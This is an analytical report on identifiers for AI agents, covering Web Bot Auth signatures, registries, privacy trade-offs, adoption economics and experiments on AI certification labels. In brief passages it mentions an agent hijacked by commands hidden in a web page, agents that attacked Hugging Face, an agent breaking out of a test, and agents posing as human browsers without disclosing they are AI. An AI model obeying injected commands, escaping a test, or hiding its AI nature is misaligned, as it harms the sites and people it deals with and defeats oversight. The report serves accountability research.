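Operators in the example signed to get better access, without anyone having to trust anyone else. They would have signed even if they thought the identifier gave websites no useful information. A powerful intermediary can therefore start an identifier scheme without first persuading the public, a step that a safety label requires.

The web has intermediaries of about the necessary size. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for how websites could state and enforce conditions for automated visitors, reports that more than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their delivery. For websites that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks AI agents and training crawlers from pages with advertising. The rule covers agents as a category, and Cloudflare's "Verified" status for bots no longer guarantees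 admission. A signature alone is therefore worth less to an operator than the 100 in the example, and Cloudflare's share of the web might not be enough.

An intermediary could also start a scheme by promising to refund the 20 to any operator that signs, unless more than a fifth of websites end up checking. If operators believe the promise, signing carries no risk, so they all sign, websites start checking, and the intermediary never pays a refund. But someone must stand to gain enough from the scheme to make such a promise. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, found that when only one of two rival technologies has a "sponsor", an owner who will invest in promoting it, that technology can win even if it is the worse one. So the identifier that spreads may simply be the one a large company backs.

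The example also shows that an identifier spreads only if agents without one are treated worse. But a shop that turns away every unsigned agent while nine in ten honest agents are unsigned loses most of its agent customers, so early on it will probably be lenient. Once nearly all honest agents sign, the shop can turn the rest away without losing many customers, but by then the penalty is no longer needed to get agents to sign.

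### Staying with the old standard

Websites already recognise automated visitors by the name a program gives, the network address it comes from, or a token they issued when its owner opened an account. Anyone can copy a name, and a token works only on the website that issued it, but nearly everyone's software supports these methods.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with a poor standard when a better one is available. They found that it can't if all firms want the same thing and know this about one another, because the first to switch can count on the rest to follow. If firms are unsure what the others want, they may all keep the old standard, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". In the example, an operator would start signing with confidence if it knew every website's costs. Real operators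 don't know them, which is one reason standards meetings and public announcements matter.

Even firms that expect the new standard to win have a reason to wait. Farrell and Saloner point out in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) that when a transition is gradual, early adopters bear most of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else. Suppose 10 percent of websites check signatures in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third, and an operator that signs breaks even at 20 percent. An operator that signs from the start loses money in the first year, breaks even in the second and profits in the third. One that waits until the third year makes the same profit without the earlier loss. If all operators wait, websites have no signatures to check, and the growth to 30 percent never happens.

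Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which people move to a new standard without counting the losses of those stranded on the old one. If 80 operators gain 10 each by moving to signatures, and websites then shut out 20 hobbyists who can't sign, at a loss of 50 each, the switch goes ahead even though the total loss of 1,000 exceeds the total gain of 800.

Large companies can exploit both effects. According to Farrell and Saloner, announcing a product in advance can decide whether people adopt it, and a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. A network provider that credibly announced favourable treatment for signed agents could get operators to sign before it had checked any signatures. If it also ran its own registry for free for a few years, a better registry might never get started.

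### The proposal in "IDs for AI Systems"

The fullest argument for giving agents identifiers is *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and nine colleagues. They argue that each running instance needs an identifier, not only the model, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. A user may have given one session harmful instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked another by hiding commands in a web page it read. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads an inspector to the maintenance record of that particular aircraft, not only to facts about the type.

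AI instances are harder to keep track of than aircraft. Chan and colleagues suggest that if a user asks for a second version of an answer and continues both conversations, each should get its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. An agent that creates helpers should pass on such a link too. But a user can break the chain by copying the text of one session into a new one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a newer scheme based on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and standards bodies. They want identifiers that can handle copying and merging, and that work for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

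An ID in this sense contains an identifier and facts about the instance, called "attributes". Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three: the system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances that created this one or were created by it. Other attributes, such as the user's identity, might be visible only to the authorities and only where the stakes are high.

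The recipient also needs to know that the ID is genuine. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to someone else, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and existing methods of binding a record to content can deal with these attacks. The proposal sets aside the serious questions of whether the recipient should trust the ID's issuer and whether the attributes are accurate. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have been genuine but out of date.

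Chan and colleagues give three cases in which IDs would help. In the first, a shopping agent malfunctions and floods several websites with bad requests. Each website can block the agent on its own, but the company running it needs a shared ID to see that all the complaints concern the same agent and shut it down. In the second, an outside auditor checks that nobody has hijacked an agent and adds a certificate to its ID, so that another person's agent can safely deal with it. In the third, an agent running a scam creates many others to make phone calls. If the phone company has recorded their IDs, police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might be able to do this with network addresses, so the ID may only save time.

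In these cases, the people who benefit from an ID are mostly not the ones who would have to present it, and a scammer would much rather not have one. Chan and colleagues look for demand among the parties that agents deal with. Governments want to investigate fraud and could require banks to ask for IDs before large transactions, although that would be a mandate. Companies whose online services are used by agents want less abuse and could build agent connections that require an ID. Large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents, and software could warn its users about them, much as browsers warn about websites without a secure connection.

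All these measures treat agents without an ID worse, as the example requires. Chan and colleagues recommend mild treatment for now. Services could limit how many requests an unidentified agent makes, but should still let it in. They also want requirements only where agents can do a lot of damage, chiefly by moving large sums or contacting people. Mild treatment protects people who run their own agents, but in the example it causes a push by 30 percent of websites to fail. Focusing on payments and phone calls may avoid this problem, because a few banks and phone companies control most access to them. Those companies could reach 40 percent of their own small market much more easily than anyone could reach 40 percent of the web.

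The scheme proposed by Hadfield and colleagues has a similar problem. They say it could start without new laws if companies adopted existing standards. A website could ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that the agent is registered, or ask for details. This is easy for websites, but operators have little reason to register if most websites ignore identity.

### Privacy for the people behind agents

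Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, explains why agents could reveal more about their users than web browsing does. A record of visits to airline websites reveals that somebody wants to fly. An agent's instructions might reveal that its user needs a flight suited to her medical condition, has a limited budget, and is travelling to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. If several websites can link the agent's requests to one identifier, they can combine them to learn much more about her.

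Chan and colleagues recognise that an agent's ID could be used to track its user, much as cookies are used to track people across websites. Timestamps and incident reports could identify a user even if the ID contains no name. The company running the agents may also keep a list matching IDs to accounts, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. Service providers might start to rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

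The most developed reply is the "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" central to Hadfield and colleagues' scheme. In online login systems, "pairwise" means that a person has a different code at each website, so two websites can't match their records. An agent's owner registers with a third party, and only that third party can connect the code to a legal person, much as a vehicle authority can connect a number plate to a car's owner. A neutral custodian could hold sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. Chowdhury's design uses the same method for subscriptions, so a newspaper can tell that a visiting agent acts for a subscriber, but not which one.

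Pairwise codes solve much of the problem but remove some of the benefits of IDs. The websites flooded by the malfunctioning agent could no longer see that they were all dealing with the same one, and would have to check with the registry. The codes also don't hide the contents of an agent's requests, and a rare medical condition plus a destination may be enough to identify someone. The custodian protects people only in countries where a court can refuse a government's demand for the data.

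Flanagan suggests first asking what a website needs to know, before identifying anybody. A hotel may need proof that an agent is authorized to spend up to 300 euros, which it can get without knowing who authorized it. Such proof suits routine purchases, but if something goes wrong, the hotel still needs a way to find someone responsible. Another option is to require IDs only from agents that companies and governments run, which would spare private users but miss the phone scammer.

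### Power for whoever runs the registry

A registry that everyone relies on can charge high fees, exclude applicants or serve the interests of a government. Network effects make this more likely because they can leave users with only one registry. Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, with some simple numbers, illustrates how. Suppose that two companies run registries at no cost. The keenest user would pay 100 for an entry that nobody else could look up, the next 99, the next 98 and so on, down to negative amounts for users who find registration a nuisance. Each user would also pay 20 times the square root of the number of users they expect in the registry.

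| Arrangement | Users of A | Users of B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, and users expect an even split | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Separate, and users expect only A to survive | 187 | 0 | 34,800 | 0 |
| Linked, so that a user of one can look up both | 148 | 148 | 21,900 | 21,900 |

The two registries are equally good, yet A takes the whole market if users expect it to. Linking them serves the most people, 296, and leaves the model with only one outcome, so expectations no longer decide the result. But a dominant A would lose about 12,900 by agreeing to the link, so it refuses. This matches Katz and Shapiro's general finding that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

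A website can check an identifier without a central registry. Under Web Bot Auth, it can fetch an operator's public key from the operator's own web address. In Chowdhury's tests, his software for checking signatures and enforcing a website's terms added 0.2 to 0.65 milliseconds per request, so a small website could run it itself. However, he also found that every existing mechanism that enforces access, rather than just stating a preference, makes the website send its traffic through a particular company. Even with an open standard for signatures, that company decides by default how much weight to give a signature, and it can withdraw a bot's good standing, as Cloudflare now does when a bot misuses content.

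People who run agents on their own computers have the most to lose if websites start to require IDs. Chan and colleagues warn that these users could be locked out or forced to go through a large company, and suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. A similar service for agents would keep the cost down, but it would be harder to automate. Let's Encrypt confirms that somebody controls a website, which software can test, while tying an agent to a legal person takes an identity check, and somebody has to store the results. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how to avoid the known problems with the bodies that issue website certificates.

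### Identity and good intent

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new identity systems for agents identify an agent without showing whether to give it access. Chowdhury's proposal would have agents sign a statement of purpose, such as "search" or "training". He acknowledges that the signature proves who made the statement and that nobody changed it, but that the statement may still be false.

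Identity makes it possible to punish bad conduct afterwards. If an operator declares that it only wants to index pages for search and then republishes them in full, the signed declaration is evidence against it, and websites can refuse its agents from then on. How much this deters depends on what the operator would lose. In the example, signing is worth 80 a year once everybody has joined. If a fraud earns 60 and a new identity costs 20, the fraudster can register again after each fraud. If the registry ties identities to legal persons and turns away anyone it has expelled, the fraudster loses 80 a year for as long as the ban lasts. The registry can deter fraud because it knows who is behind each agent, but that knowledge also threatens privacy. A scheme that gives it up to protect users therefore loses much of its power against repeat offenders.

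Deterrence also depends on the culprit being the registered owner. An attacker who steals an ID can get an innocent user blamed for spam or a break-in, which is why Chan and colleagues say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its ID, because the agent keeps presenting it. In other cases nobody intended the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hadfield and colleagues use the incident to argue for IDs, since investigators could trace these agents to OpenAI but might be unable to trace the agents in a future attack. An agent that has broken out of a test doesn't need to show an ID, though, unless the systems it reaches turn away agents without one.

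## Experiments on how users respond to AI labels

A developer gains from a safety label only if users act on it, by choosing the labelled system over a rival or by paying more for it. Signalling theory assumes that users respond this way. Researchers can test this by showing a label to some people and not to others, then comparing how the two groups rate or use a system. Most studies have asked people for their opinion of a system described on a screen, but one from 2026 paid people according to how well the systems they chose performed. Some of the labels tested certify that a system is trustworthy overall, while others give a measurement such as accuracy.

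### Stated trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of a certification label for AI with ordinary users. It used the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label. To get this label, a company requests an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 laypeople and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample that matched the census for age and gender. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label and rated the same systems again, this time with the label.

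After participants saw a label, their average trust in AI systems for high-stakes uses rose from 49 to 58, and their willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61. The increases were smaller for low-stakes uses, from 67 to 73 and from 72 to 76. 81 percent said they would rather use an AI system with a label, and 6 percent preferred one without. Between the two ratings, participants answered questions such as whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some of the increase may come from the procedure.

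In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) report three experiments, funded by Portugal's national science foundation, in which only some participants saw a label. In the first, 128 people recruited mostly through social media imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. On a scale from 1 to 7, the half who saw a certification label rated their intention to use such systems 1.1 points higher than the other half did, and their trust 0.8 to 1 point higher.

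The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The plain label raised intention by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 2.5. The detailed label also produced more trust. These results go against advice to keep such labels short. The third experiment tested the detailed label on 846 people, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. It raised intention by only about 0.6 points.

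The third figure is the most useful because it comes from the largest and most representative sample. With the label, average intention was 4.04, almost the middle of the scale, so the label moved the average from slightly reluctant to undecided. Participants had also read that a specialised foundation awarded the label after a panel of experts verified that the system met the criteria, which gave anyone who believed it a good reason to give a higher rating. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a label that people accept on the researchers' word. A new label on a real product would first have to earn that acceptance. The researchers also did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

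In the third experiment, each participant rated two systems, and the second never had a label. People who had just seen a labelled system gave the second one an average intention score of 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who had seen no label. The labelled system gained about 0.6 points and its unlabelled competitor lost about 0.3. The theory of unravelling requires buyers to think worse of sellers who disclose nothing, and these participants did so slightly. However, they had read an explicit statement that the second system "has not received a certification label". An app store is unlikely to point this out, and users who don't notice that a label is missing won't penalise the developer.

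### Two studies without an effect

Other researchers found that labels made no difference. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000. They could give any part of it to an adviser to invest, and the rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation. One group got a robo-adviser, an AI system that manages investments, with no information about its quality. Another got the same robo-adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection company known for testing cars. A third read that computer scientists had formally verified the robo-adviser, meaning they had proved mathematically that it worked correctly for every possible client. The last group got a certified human adviser. A research centre funded by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for the study.

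| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum handed over | Median sum handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Human adviser, certified | 3.27 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a statistically significant effect on trust or on the sum handed over. Tausch and colleagues still see a hint of an effect in the higher median sum for the verified system, and suggest that such assurances might change behaviour without people noticing. The evidence for this is thin because participants tended to choose round numbers, so the median can jump by €15,000 when a few people change their minds. The money was also imaginary, so the sums reflect stated intentions rather than real behaviour.

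The results don't rule out a modest effect on investment. Answers varied so widely that the certificate could have raised investment by around €10,000 or lowered it by around €5,000. But if it had raised trust as much as the Swiss label did, relative to the spread of answers, a study of this size would very probably have detected the effect.

In the same study, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher handed over about €14,000 more. The Swiss label raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations, which would correspond to roughly €4,000, or 8 percent of the average sum. This estimate assumes that trust caused the larger investments, but some people may simply be more willing both to trust an adviser and to invest.

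The adviser's results had a much larger effect. At the end, participants read that the adviser had either gained 10 percent or lost 3 percent a year over five years. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.9 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.4, although they had read that the market was partly responsible. Tausch and colleagues had expected certified and verified advisers to lose more trust after a failure, because people would feel let down, but found no clear sign of this. If real users react the same way, a certificate will matter mainly before they have experience with a system.

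The wording may explain why the TÜV certificate had so little effect and the MyJob label had so much. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate for FinBot, a robo-adviser, covered standards and processes but "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This accurately describes most management certificates. The MyJob label came with an assurance that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Nobody has yet compared the two descriptions on the same system. If the wording is the reason, an honest label may be less persuasive than a vague one, even from a well-known company like TÜV.

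The other study that found no effect is an earlier one by Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) on certification labels for AI. According to Tausch and colleagues, participants considered a seal for mathematical proof more important than seals for transparency or training data, but the seal did not increase their trust in the system.

### The trust tipping point

Wischnewski and colleagues explained their result with the "trust tipping point", an idea from research by Adam and colleagues (2020) on the seals that online shops display. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label can raise people's trust in a system only if that trust is below a certain threshold. On this account, the labels in the 2024 study failed because participants' trust in the systems was already above that threshold.

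The idea that labels stop helping once trust in a system passes a threshold is plausible and, like signalling theory, implies that well-known developers have less to gain from a label than unknown ones. But researchers describe the tipping point inconsistently. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at both extremes. If so, a label should not help a very distrusted system, as it should if there is only an upper threshold.

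The Swiss survey partly fits the threshold version. Trust in the high-stakes systems started at 49 and rose by 9 points, while trust in the low-stakes systems started at 67 and rose by less than 7. However, a rating scale that ends at 100 can produce this pattern by itself, since someone who starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5. The label also still raised trust in systems that people already trusted fairly well.

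The 2026 experiments fit less well. De Almeida and colleagues also compared high-stakes systems with low-stakes ones, such as a music recommender. Participants started with less confidence in the competence of the high-stakes systems, but the label raised confidence by about the same amount for both kinds. The difference in starting confidence was only about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 7, so this was a weak test.

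Comparing the MyJob experiments with the robo-adviser study raises a stronger objection. In the largest MyJob experiment, trust in the competence of an unlabelled system was 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust in the robo-adviser without a certificate was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both are slightly above the middle of their scales, where either version of the tipping point predicts a similar response. But the MyJob label raised trust by 0.8 points, while the robo-adviser certificate did not raise it at all. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differed, but starting trust alone does not seem to explain why some labels work. A proper test would give people systems with good, mixed and bad records, and randomly add the same label to some of each.

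### Choices that cost money

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, paid people for good decisions instead of asking about trust. Their 330 participants each judged 30 cases, deciding whether a skin image showed cancer, whether a loan applicant should get the loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They received £2.50 plus about 10 pence for each correct answer. In each round, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Participants then learned whether the answer was correct, and ten new systems replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it. Delft University of Technology's AI initiative and three research programmes helped fund the work.

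The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and what people could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy figure from tests, which was about 90 percent for every good system and about 65 percent for most bad ones. The other third of the bad systems also showed about 90 percent, because they did well in tests but failed on new cases. With full disclosure, participants also saw a rating of the data used to train each system, which exposed all the bad ones. The researchers tested no disclosure and partial disclosure with 50 participants each for every number of bad systems. They tested full disclosure only with nine bad systems, using 30 participants.

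Earlier studies suggest that people get about 55 percent of such cases right on their own. Whether they should use an AI system therefore depends on how good the one they pick is likely to be, which follows from the experiment's design.

| Bad systems among the ten | Correct answers from a random pick | Correct answers from a pick with a high accuracy figure | Decisions people handed over | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with partial disclosure |
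|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Six | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (may be chance) |

The fourth column combines the groups with no and partial disclosure, because their rates did not differ significantly. People should have handed over almost every decision when there were three bad systems and almost none when there were nine. They did hand over fewer decisions when there were more bad systems, but they did not adjust nearly enough, and they learned little in 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

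Partial disclosure helped people choose better systems but did not make them use AI more often. Participants who saw accuracy figures mostly avoided systems with low figures, so more of the decisions they handed over were correct. When six systems were bad, twice as many as in the best market, the figures almost made up for the difference. The benefit shrank when nine were bad, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that the figures may have been harder to use there. But much of the decline follows from the design. Three of the four systems with a high figure were bad in that market, so even someone who always chose a system with a high figure would usually get a bad one.

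Full disclosure had a much larger effect, adding about three correct answers per ten decisions. But participants still handed over only 58 percent of their decisions, although they could see which system would be right nine times out of ten. They got about five fewer correct answers out of 30 than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues suggest several explanations, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and distrust that remains even when people know the facts. The small stakes may also have contributed, since five correct answers were worth about 50 pence, which some people may gladly give up to judge the hotel reviews themselves.

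This result is encouraging for a single developer, whose label only has to win customers from worse systems, as the accuracy figures did. It is less encouraging for an industry body that hopes labels will increase the use of AI. The stated intentions in the MyJob experiments suggest that they would, but when people could earn money by using better systems, information about quality did not noticeably change how often they used an AI system unless it removed all doubt.

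Every system in the experiment's partial-disclosure market showed its true figure, even a poor one of 65 percent, whereas developers in a voluntary scheme could leave such a figure out. Erlei and colleagues think voluntary disclosure can achieve only so much because sellers tend to reveal only good news, and they favour enforceable rules. The experiment also differs from a voluntary scheme in that its bad systems were worse than tossing a coin, which makes avoiding them unusually valuable.

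All systems also cost the same, and none of the other studies asked people to pay more for a labelled one. The experiments show that some labels change ratings and choices, but not how much more users would pay for a labelled system, which decides whether a mark is worth its cost.

People who made a bad choice in this experiment bore the loss themselves, so the results don't show how users would respond to a label about harm to strangers. Erlei and colleagues also warn that users may underestimate safety and fairness risks even with full disclosure, because safety and fairness are harder to quantify.

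### Trust that a system has not earned

A label that raises trust is good for users only if the system deserves that trust. The Swiss survey and the MyJob experiments can't show whether it does, because the systems existed only as descriptions. The same label on a dangerous hiring tool would presumably have raised trust just as much. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

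The paid experiment varied the quality of the AI systems, so it could detect misplaced trust. When nine systems were bad, participants would have done better by answering nearly everything themselves, but they handed over a third of their decisions. The accuracy figures did not cause this, because people who saw only the systems' names handed over about as many. So an incomplete label did not draw people into using AI or deter them from it, even when most of the systems with a high accuracy figure were bad.

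People may also assume a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor (1999) on WebTrust, a seal accountants used to vouch for an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although it did not cover product quality. Users would make the same mistake if they took an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a judgment of a particular chatbot.

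In the Swiss interviews, 11 of 12 interviewees thought the label's security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only 2 of 12 thought so about "fair user interaction". In the survey, only 55 percent agreed that the label dealt with their concerns about AI. Several interviewees wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label's criteria did not include. Interviewees also feared that there would be too many labels, as with organic food.

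People who work with AI misread labels too. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, mostly software developers, engineers and managers, about a label modelled on the EU's energy label. It used colours and letters to grade image-recognition models on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness, meaning how well the model performs when somebody slightly alters a picture. One interviewee thought robustness meant that the model rarely gives made-up answers. Others didn't know what the colours meant or how the overall grade was calculated. Most still liked the label because it saved time, and one compared using it to shopping for a washing machine.

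The interviewees also talked more about energy use after seeing it on the label, and Fischer and colleagues conclude that labels can steer people's attention. If so, whoever chooses the items on a safety label also influences which risks buyers ask about. The evidence is weak because the interviewers asked how important the displayed properties were. The researchers were also studying an idea that Fischer had proposed before, and five of the 16 interviewees had worked with at least one of them.

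These practitioners are the participants most like the business customers who buy most certified AI, whereas the other studies recruited members of the public. Tausch and colleagues expect professionals who buy robo-advisers for banks to respond more strongly to a certificate because they understand what it proves. The interviews only partly support this. Many interviewees wanted an independent, official body to issue labels but couldn't say which one, and nearly half worried that an issuer could be biased, bribed or tricked. The head of a small AI company said he would rather test the models himself.

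## How far agent identifiers, registries and content credentials have spread

Unlike a safety label, an identifier can spread before the public trusts it, as long as somebody checks it. Researchers and security companies have begun to count how many developers have adopted identifiers.

### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found through searches by language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the outside world and cope with vague instructions. It also needed a large audience, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain AI industry bodies or had signed certain safety commitments. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks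 without programming skills. The 30 are 12 chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent, 5 browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 platforms on which companies build agents for office work.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stops, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index therefore records what developers disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets the same entry on testing as one that never tests.

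Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent connect to outside tools such as a calendar or a customer database. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests.

The comparison slightly favors MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, half a year before anyone proposed the signing method. Many office agents also work mainly inside a company's own databases and have few websites to identify themselves to. But even among the 17 chat and browser agents, only one signed.

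Early adopters also gain more from MCP than from signatures. MCP needs both agents and toolmakers, so it has network effects too, but each new connection is useful by itself, such as one that lets a developer's agent read a customer's database. An operator has almost no reason to sign if only one website checks signatures. MCP also lets an agent do more, while a signature mostly helps the website, which can then block the agent more reliably.

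Simpler ways of identifying an agent were also uncommon. Seven of the 30 agents had a fixed name and a published list of network addresses by which websites could recognise them. Six made their visits look like a person's by presenting themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connecting from home or local addresses. The product Browser Use advertised that its agent browses "like a human". For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

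### Certificates without test results

The index has eight safety fields per agent, and 135 of the 240 are empty. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and Staufer and colleagues could document outside testing for only three. For half the agents, developers cited a safety framework, which is their general policy on AI risks. Only four agents had a system card written for the agent itself and not just for the model inside it.

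Compliance certificates were much more common. Only five agents had no documented certificate, and four of those came from companies incorporated in China, which may hold certificates without publicising them. Most of the certificates, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern the company's information security, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management. None of them measures how often the agent does something harmful.

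HubSpot, which offers the Breeze platform for building office agents, lists SOC 2 among its compliance marks. It also reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. A business customer can mark the requirement as met on its supplier questionnaire and still know little about the agent.

Large AI companies disclosed the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents each had information in only one. The researchers did not measure safety, so the results do not show that companies that disclose more have safer agents. The pattern runs against the theory's prediction that little-known firms have the most to gain from proving their quality. Publishing safety tests may cost less for a company that already runs them for its models.

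### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is based on the method ChatGPT Agent uses and has three steps. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, describes them in *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, and Rijo (2026) gives the detailed rules in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

First, the operator publishes its public key in a small file at a fixed place on its own web domain.

The agent then signs each request by adding three lines: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address where the key can be found. The signature must cover the domain of the website the agent is visiting, so a dishonest shop can't reuse the agent's signed request at a bank. It must also include the times it was made and expires. The draft standard recommends an expiry of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare, which doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before, advises about a minute.

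Finally, the website, or the network company in front of it, fetches the key and verifies the signature. Most websites leave this to the network company, which can fetch a key once and use it for thousands of sites. Akamai checks signatures on its own servers and lets each site's owner decide whether to allow, question, delay or block the agent.

The operator's lasting identity is its web address, so it can replace its keys regularly without losing its reputation. If a key is stolen, the operator can only delete it from its file, and a website that has saved a copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes that copy.

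A valid signature doesn't show whether a bot is good or bad, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard* notes, or even that an AI is involved. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a simple script can send requests under an authenticated agent's identity. They suggest that websites set short reading puzzles that are easy for language models but not for simple scripts. In their tests, eight language models got 96.5 percent of the answers right, using about 1,650 tokens (units of text) per puzzle. A website that wants to reserve its services for agents would need a test like this as well as signatures.

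### From one company's proposal to a draft standard

Cloudflare published the idea on 15 May 2025. On 1 July it began accepting signatures in its own programme for verified bots, and the same day it opened a trial that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page. Websites have to identify a crawler to charge it, so Cloudflare had a commercial reason to want signatures. In August it added a category for agents that act for individual users.

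The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, got involved later. According to Rijo, it approved a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. For about ten months the group had no documents of its own while companies were already using the protocol, so official approval can't explain the early use. Adoption by a working group is only a stage on the way to a standard, and the text may still change.

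Four large companies now sign at least some requests.

| Company | What it signs | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent's requests | All requests, according to the 2025 index |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from agents built on its Bedrock AgentCore service | Not stated |
| Google | Google-Agent, which fetches pages for users | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Meta | Its Muse assistant and its search crawler Meta-WebIndexer | Few requests, since about 12 October 2026 |

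Meta did not announce the signatures. Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed them and described them on LinkedIn (Rijo 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). At the end of October, Meta's guide for website owners still described only checks of network addresses.

Meta has good reason to sign Muse's requests. Muse runs on a computer in the cloud, and 99.3 percent of its requests in a DataDome sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Websites have long been suspicious of traffic from data centres, and a signature lets Meta show that a particular visitor is its assistant and not a scraper. ChatGPT Agent also runs on a hosted computer. Signing is less useful for Comet, which runs on the user's own device, so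 its visits already look like the user's. The signers so far fit this pattern, although four companies are too few to prove it.

On the website side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its keys with Cloudflare. Akamai, DataDome and HUMAN Security, another bot-detection firm, also check signatures. Platforms such as Shopify do too, or at least have built in support. Small websites can rely on these companies to check signatures without handling keys themselves. These companies are providing the push by a few intermediaries that the earlier example of agents and websites required.

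Visa and Mastercard were early adopters, working with Cloudflare in October 2025 to build Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same kind of signature. Shops can use it to check an agent before accepting its payment. Card networks have an interest in checking agents because they already deal with fraud. If they refused payments from unsigned agents, signing would become a gatekeeper requirement for anyone selling a shopping agent. So far they only offer shops a way to check, which is much weaker than a requirement.

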